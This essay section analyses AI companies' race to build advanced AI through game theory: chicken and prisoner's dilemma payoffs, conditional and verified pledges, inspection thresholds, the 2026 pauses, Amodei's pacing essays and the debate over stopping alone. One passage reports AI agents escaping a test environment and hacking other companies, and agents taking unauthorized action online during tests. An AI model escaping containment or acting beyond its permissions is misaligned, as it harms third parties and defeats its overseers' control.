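In 2023, a supporter of logical decision theory argued on an online forum that rival AI companies should slow down even without an agreement. Suppose Alice and Bob run companies that are each trying to build a superintelligence that would remake the world according to its owner's values. On this argument, both should slow down, and whoever wins should instruct the superintelligence to serve a mixture of both sets of values, but only if the loser would have done the same.

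The argument relies on the winner's superintelligence being able to tell whether the loser would really have shared. If Bob only pretends, Alice's system will detect it and give him nothing. Bob therefore benefits from Alice's win only if he slows down and would share. Alice's system responds to what it later learns about Bob, so no choice has to influence the past.

A critic replied with a model in which the whole future is worth 1 to whoever controls it. Catastrophe is certain if both companies speed up and impossible otherwise. A company that speeds up alone wins 80% of the time. If winners keep everything, the payoffs are 0.8 for speeding up alone, 0.5 for slowing together, 0.2 for slowing alone and 0 for speeding up together. These payoffs make the race a game of chicken. Bob would rather accept 0.2 than get nothing, so Alice has a reason to convince him that she will never slow down.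 If he tries the same tactic, both may end up with nothing.

The critic also doubted that the promise to share is credible. The winner has to keep it after winning, when doing so no longer brings any benefit, and by then somebody else may be in charge. A logical decision theorist would answer that the winner should keep the promise, just as the rescued traveler from section 4 should pay the driver after reaching town. But this helps only if whoever controls the winning system follows the theory and the rival can count on that while there is still time to slow down.

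By the critic's numbers, losing a share of the future may also be too weak a punishment. If Bob speeds up alone and keeps whatever he wins, he gets 0.8 on average. If both slow down and share equally, each gets half the future, which is worth only 0.5 if value is proportional to the share. But if Bob values half the future nearly as much as all of it, say at 0.9, slowing down and sharing is better for him than speeding up. That valuation is plausible for someone who mainly wants a long and comfortable life, but less so for someone who wants to shape as much of the future as possible.

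### Whether the race is played only once

AI companies release new models every few months and can respond to their rivals, so in one sense the race is repeated. One of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's objections to racing is that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race, which depends on this repetition.

Abraham and colleagues also study a repeated version, in which AGI may arrive in any round and ends the game when it does. In one strategy they consider, both countries keep to the baseline pace until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. With the payoffs from their prisoner's dilemma above and no income before AGI arrives, continued restraint is worth 6. A country that accelerates gets 7.4 on average if AGI arrives in that round, and 5 if it doesn't, because its rival then accelerates too. Restraint is therefore better if the chance of AGI arriving in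 any one round is below about 42%. Income before AGI can raise or lower this threshold, depending on whether caution or speed earns more from early products.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the companies' situation more closely. Two profit-maximizing firms can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, and it would end both firms' profits permanently. At low levels of danger, racing is an equilibrium, but lasting joint restraint from an equal start is not. At intermediate levels, both racing and "pacing" are equilibria, and at high levels racing is no longer an equilibrium. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety and waits for safety or its rival. Faster safety research and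 more patient firms both make pacing easier to sustain.

Each of these firms holds back because of the danger and because of how its rival would respond, so they don't need to think alike or care about each other. Similarly, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can credibly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too. Even a causal decision theorist would accept this influence on rivals as a reason for the company to slow down.

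Such responses become ineffective if one release could give a company a decisive lead. In the RAND example, restraint breaks down once the chance of AGI in the current round rises above 42%, because retaliation would probably come too late. Companies may also disagree about when they have reached that point, since each knows more about its own unreleased models than its rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a firm can build a larger lead before anyone responds. A company that privately expects its next model to settle the race is already playing a one-shot game, even if its rivals expect many more rounds.

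## Pledges to slow AI development

AI companies that can't count on thinking alike can still make promises to each other. A promise to slow down can take several forms:

- An *unconditional pledge* commits a company to slow down whatever its rivals do.
- A *conditional pledge* commits it to slow down if named rivals do the same.
- A *verified pledge* is a conditional pledge that companies can check, soon enough to respond if one of them breaks it.

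If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, a rival that believes a company's unconditional pledge to slow down gets 5 by racing and 3 by slowing down, so it races. The company that made the pledge also does better by breaking it, whatever the rival does. An unconditional pledge is more useful in a stag hunt, because a rival that believes the pledge prefers to slow down too.

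A conditional pledge runs into the regress objection if nobody can check it, even though it seems safer. Suppose two companies each promise to slow down if the other does, and neither can see inside the other's data centers. Choosing whether to keep the pledge is then a second prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, like the hidden choice of rules in section 6, so racing is as attractive as it was before the promises.

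Verification changes the payoffs of cheating because others can respond to it. Suppose rivals catch a cheater with probability *d*, early enough to start racing themselves and bring everyone down to 1. Cheating is then worth 5 − 4*d* on average, and keeping the pledge is worth 3, so a company should keep it if *d* is above one half. In general, *d* must be above:

(T − R) / (T − P)

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from section 9's illustrative model of the race, the threshold is about 61%. The table compares keeping a verified pledge with racing when *d* is 0.9 and the other payoffs are standard.

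| | Column keeps the pledge | Column races |
|---|---|---|
| **Row keeps the pledge** | 3, 3 | 0.9, 1.4 |
| **Row races** | 1.4, 0.9 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, and an easy one, because Row should keep the pledge if she thinks Column is more than about 6% likely to keep it. False alarms by the inspectors weaken the arrangement, though. If each honest company has a 10% chance of setting one off, and any alarm makes both companies race, each company's expected payoff when both keep the pledge is only 2.62. The inspectors then have to catch about 55% of cheaters instead of 50%, taking into account that a cheater's honest rival may also set off a false alarm.

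### Promises and pauses before September 2026

OpenAI made an unusual pledge in its 2018 charter to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was close enough and careful enough. The pledge also requires the company that is behind to stop competing, and in section 9's example that company had the most to gain by racing.

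Anthropic's early pledge was closer to unconditional, because it depended mainly on the company's own models. Under a policy first published in 2023, Anthropic would pause training if its models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

In June, Anthropic instead called for a way for developers to slow down or pause together. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports that this would happen if AI systems were improving themselves faster than society could manage the risks. Axios describes Anthropic as the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism.

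The employee petition mentioned in section 9, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed in July. Its website lists 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. None of them promised to slow down. They said the world lacks the tools to slow automated AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

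One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, valued the statement for creating common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. It would help companies in a stag hunt, where each might be holding back only because it doubts that the others will cooperate, but it wouldn't remove the temptation to cheat in a prisoner's dilemma.

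Two companies paused some training that summer, though neither did so to keep a pledge. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. About two weeks later, Anthropic temporarily halted some reinforcement learning, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

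Anthropic had also found that its agents had taken unauthorized action on the internet during tests, so similar accidents could have led both companies to pause even if neither had been watching the other. The two pauses are therefore better evidence that companies will sometimes stop when their own systems alarm them than that one company will stop because another has.

### The September essay and its sequel

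*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 12, 2026) proposes slowing the rate at which AI models improve, without halting training. The plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't slow development by itself.

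*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how quickly rivals responded. Within an hour Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that afternoon that companies needed to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction that evening but said the details needed work. None of these messages included a date, a limit or a penalty.

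Altman soon called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Amodei had written that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared both companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know they were only seeking favorable regulation.

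On November 30, Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that partly answers the dare. He outlines a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most advanced models. He also describes steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily and hopes to formalize over time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

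| Measure | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic has begun working with them; OpenAI has said it will follow |
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Anthropic's own decision |
| 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones | Anthropic's own commitment, as an experiment |
| 60- to 90-day wait for all leading companies | Proposal for a law |
| Limits on the rate of progress across companies | Proposal that needs government support |
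| Agreement with China on the pace of AI | Proposal |

No rival has to match the first three measures, and Anthropic could reverse them as it reversed its earlier commitments to pause.

These pledges may also slow AI less than they appear to. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its median estimate is that Anthropic's 14-day pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait as AI took over more of its research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. A 60- to 90-day wait would add about two months.

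Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is measuring what Anthropic risks losing to competitors, while Lifland is measuring how much time the world gains. Both can be right, because a delay can hurt the company and still add very little safety.

Small steps limit how much a company loses by slowing down first. Suppose two companies divide a large slowdown into ten stages, each with a tenth of the standard payoffs. A company that takes the first stage alone loses 0.1 points compared with racing, instead of 1, and can stop there if the other doesn't follow. But both can foresee the final stage, after which neither can retaliate. Both players in Flood and Dresher's experiment defected on their hundredth and last move for the same reason.

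Amodei also thinks good practices spread without any agreement. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in adopting the practice. This would make some kinds of restraint profitable, so a company could adopt them without falling behind. It works best for practices that recruits or customers value and that barely slow development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race for capability while encouraging them to compete on safety.

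### What inspectors can check

The programs in section 7 could cooperate because each could read the code that the other would run. A company has no such code to show, and its managers can change their minds after publishing a policy, so an inspector has to keep monitoring what the company does.

Embedded evaluators are meant to verify pledges about pace, and Amodei considers them the key to doing so. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, and would check training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Ongoing access is better than reading a company's policy, because evaluators could notice when the company stopped following it.

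Giving evaluators access doesn't let rivals respond if the evaluators report their findings only to the company. The evaluators also have to be able to see everywhere the company trains models, and the company must not be able to send them away when they find something.

A promise to train only when a model is "safe enough" is hard to check because it depends heavily on judgment, and Lifland thinks contested judgments are unavoidable given the state of risk assessment. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap has loopholes, since better algorithms get more out of the same computers, but inspectors are more likely to agree about an amount of computing power than about whether a model is safe.

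Inspectors must also catch a cheater before it gains a decisive lead. Suppose they have a 20% chance each month of noticing secret training. If a cheater needs three months to gain that lead, they have a 49% chance of catching it first, just under the 50% required with the standard payoffs. If it needs six months, the chance rises to 74%. Anything that lengthens this "breakout time", such as a smaller global supply of advanced chips, can therefore make a pledge worth keeping even if inspectors get no better at detecting cheating.

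Agreements between governments are harder to check than agreements between neighboring AI laboratories in San Francisco. Amodei thinks the most feasible international agreement is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thinks testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. He compares a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while leaving each side its deterrent. Like those caps, a speed limit would reduce what each side gives up by complying, but inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can measure how fast a laboratory is improving its software.

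*Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue by the blogger Scott Alexander, raises the possibility that China might agree to a pause and secretly evade it. The dialogue's supporter of a pause points out that both countries could keep running their existing models and stop only the training of new ones. This would make a pause much cheaper, but inspectors would have more to check, since companies can train models on many of the same chips they use to run them.

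### The dispute over stopping alone

In autumn 2026, Alexander's essay *Against SURA* ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") started a long argument. The essay, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), criticizes the view that companies worried about losing control of AI must stop building it even if others carry on. On this view, their worried employees should also quit, and a worried country should restrict AI even if its rivals don't.

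Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments. His second is a pause among the most careful companies. He doubts that a global pause will happen, so he wants careful companies to keep developing AI and build up a lead, which they would not have if they had already stopped. When AI was about to become very dangerous, they would use that lead to work on safety, then release their system just before less careful companies caught up.

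Alexander's argument is about payoffs. He thinks a careful winner is much less dangerous than a careless one, so stopping alone makes things worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company has an even chance of winning, and that its system would lead to catastrophe 20% of the time and its rival's 40%. The overall risk is 30% if the careful company stays in the race and 40% if it leaves. But its presence may also make the rival hurry. If that adds more than 10 percentage points to the overall risk, everyone is safer if the careful company leaves. If the careful company's own system would be catastrophic 35% of the time, that threshold falls to 2.5 points.

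Both sides' analogies mostly restate their estimates of these numbers. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says he hates war but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender, and wouldn't want one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace answers with the analogy of a militia that plans to overthrow the government of Mexico before the drug cartels can, promising to restore democracy afterward. It is clearly better for the more decent side to hold its ground in Alexander's examples, but in Pace's that side is creating the danger it claims to prevent.

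The case for staying in the race in order to pause later also depends on the size of the lead. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous critique (CA23, 2026), argues that Anthropic will probably have less than a month of lead to use for safety, which would greatly weaken that case. Amodei denies that Anthropic's strategy is to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

### Stopping in order to influence others

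Alexander's opponents mostly reply that stopping would change what other people do. Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause may well fail and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks reasonable versions of stopping and speaking out probably help even if it fails, and that employees who quit and raise the alarm clearly have an effect. Recent events give him some support, since the September agreement among company leaders came after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a dire warning, according to ABC News. However, Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* also credits the Hugging Face attack and fears about biological weapons, so it is unclear how much the resignation contributed.

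*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause that Alexander's definition excludes. A company would stop training its most advanced models and move the staff to safety work and products. It would define the pause to suit its own teams, then adapt the definition as others joined. If nobody followed, it would resume training.

The last condition gives a selfish rival a reason to join the pause. Suppose the companies receive the standard payoffs every month for about a year, and each can see within a month whether the other is training. One company pauses for the first month while its rival keeps training and collects 5 points. If the first company will resume training unless its rival joins, the rival gets 16 points over the year by carrying on, since both then train for eleven months, and 38 by joining after the first month. If the first company will stay paused regardless,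 the rival gets 60 by carrying on and still only 38 by joining.

The first company also risks little in the trial. If both companies race all year, it gets 12. If it pauses for a month and the rival joins with probability *f*, it gets 11 + 22*f*, which is more than 12 when *f* is above about 5%. This comparison depends on neither company knowing exactly when the race will end, because each would plan to cheat in a known last month. It also depends on a lost month reducing the company's total by no more than that month's payoff. A company with a lead of less than a month could lose first place by pausing for a month.

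Irving's argument would persuade a causal decision theorist, because it rests on the pause's effects. The same is true of the AI Futures Project's proposal that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to reach an international agreement. American development would resume only if they failed and China seemed determined to race whatever happened, and then as slowly as possible without losing the race. The group thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead.

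A pause is good evidence that a country would honor an agreement only if an insincere country would be unlikely to pause. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 30% chance that the United States would honor an agreement. If a sincere United States would pause first 80% of the time and an insincere one 10% of the time, seeing a pause should raise their estimate to 77%, which is above the two-thirds required in the stag hunt in section 9. If an insincere United States would pause 40% of the time, perhaps because a short pause wouldn't set it back, their estimate should rise only to 46%. The six-week pretraining delay is probably too short to be a strong signal.

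If China would prefer to keep racing even after the United States slowed down, convincing it that the United States is sincere would give it no reason to stop. The pause would then have to lead to an agreement that both sides could verify.

### Is a conditional pause easier to agree to?

According to Irving, Alexander argued that it is strictly easier to get companies to agree to a conditional pause than to an unconditional one. On the payoffs alone, Alexander seems right. A company that would pause whatever others did should also be willing to pause on the condition that they do too, since that commits it to less. If its rival races, a company that pledged conditionally can race too and get 1, while one that paused unconditionally gets 0.

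Irving replies that companies don't tend to act on game theory and ambiguous evidence about their rivals, as a conditional pledge would require. They must agree on what counts as a pause, decide whether a competitor has paused, and then stop profitable work on that judgment. Two companies can also each wait for the other to go first, in which case both keep their promises and neither slows down. Mintoff noticed the same problem in constrained maximizers who cooperate only with people they expect to cooperate.

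Events so far fit Irving's view. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training because of their own incidents, without having to assess anyone else's conduct. Companies have talked about a coordinated slowdown since at least June and have not begun one. But those pauses were temporary, and a company may find it much easier to pause to fix its own problems than to pause for a global agreement.

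Irving's pause also includes a condition, because the company has to decide later whether anyone has followed its lead, and the evidence will be just as ambiguous then. If the evidence is unclear, a company in Irving's pause stays stopped, whereas a company with a conditional pledge keeps racing. Staying stopped by default helps break the deadlock, but it also lets a rival prolong the pause by pretending to slow down.

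Irving is right that agreeing to a conditional pause isn't strictly easier than agreeing to an unconditional one. Whoever makes the conditional pledge loses less if rivals don't cooperate, but the pledge is harder to carry out. Good verification would remove most of that difficulty, and the conditional pledge would then probably be easier to accept.

### Rules that everyone could follow

Some of the opposition to racing doesn't depend on influencing anyone. Mowshowitz says he doesn't generally judge acts by whether they break moral rules, but that building something that might kill everyone does seem wrong in that way. People who accept such a rule should stop even if they are certain nobody will follow. The regress objection doesn't apply to them, since they aren't asking which rule would benefit them most. But the rule gives a company no reason to stop unless it already accepts the rule.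 If a company comes to care about obeying it, the company's payoffs have changed and it may no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, appeals to a more Kantian idea in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He finds in Alexander's own earlier essays the principle that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Alexander once distinguished "asymmetric" weapons, such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right, from "symmetric" ones, such as violence, which work equally well for anyone. Buterin thinks that racing so that the good side finishes first is the opposite of what those essays recommended, since any company that thinks well of itself could adopt that policy, and then they would all race.

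As an argument from universal rules, this has the same weakness as Roemer's Kantian equilibrium. It shows that a world in which every company raced to protect us from the others would be bad, which Alexander accepts, but not that one company's restraint would lead the rest to hold back. Alexander replies that he tried to think of a fair bargain first, and that failing to reach one doesn't oblige the better side to surrender.

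In the same essay, Buterin argues more convincingly that people on both sides of a conflict usually have equally good grounds for thinking themselves right. If each company's belief that it is the careful one is unreliable, each should worry less about a rival winning. This changes the payoffs directly, and in section 9's model, a company that worries less about a rival winning stops racing at a much lower level of danger. A company could accept this reasoning while caring only about its own results and without expecting anyone to imitate it. But it would have to doubt its own virtue, and Anthropic, for one, was founded on the belief that it could reduce the overall risk by taking part.

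### Developers outside the pledge

A pledge among American companies leaves out Chinese developers, many of whom release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Berkowitz observed in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. If the American companies pledge to slow down only if everyone does, one outsider can keep the pledge from taking effect. They could make it conditional only on each other, but then the outsider can keep going and catch up.

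Amodei accepts that this limits how much democracies can slow down. In his sequel, he says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose the lead is nine months and the outsider keeps moving at the leaders' original speed. If the leaders stop, the outsider catches up in nine months. If they go at half speed, catching up takes eighteen months, during which the leaders make nine months' progress. Either way, they can delay the frontier by nine months before the outsider reaches them.

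The leaders can delay the frontier for longer if the outsider's speed depends on theirs. Some Americans accuse Chinese developers of "distillation attacks", meaning that they train their models on the outputs of better ones. Buterin sympathizes with these developers and finds the label hard to take seriously. But if the accusation is true, a slowdown by the leaders would slow the outsider as well. If the outsider falls to three-quarters speed when the leaders go at half speed, it needs 36 months to catch up, and the leaders can delay the frontier by 18 months. People who think Chinese companies mostly copy American ones therefore have less reason to worry that Chinese companies would race ahead during a pause.

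The leaders could also try to lengthen their lead. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei thinks the United States has other ways of restraining China and supports three bills, one of them on chip security. The AI Futures Project would also try to slow China down if negotiations failed. Such restrictions could give American companies more time to slow down, though they may make China less willing to join an agreement later.

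Open-weight models also complicate verification. A company that runs its models on its own servers can withdraw a dangerous one, but a developer that has released a model's weights can't recall the copies. If it joins the pledge later, it can only promise not to release a better model. Axios reports that open-weight models are catching up with the leaders and putting advanced capabilities beyond the control of any single company or government. A pledge has to slow the developers that can still be monitored before the capabilities it is meant to delay reach people nobody can inspect.
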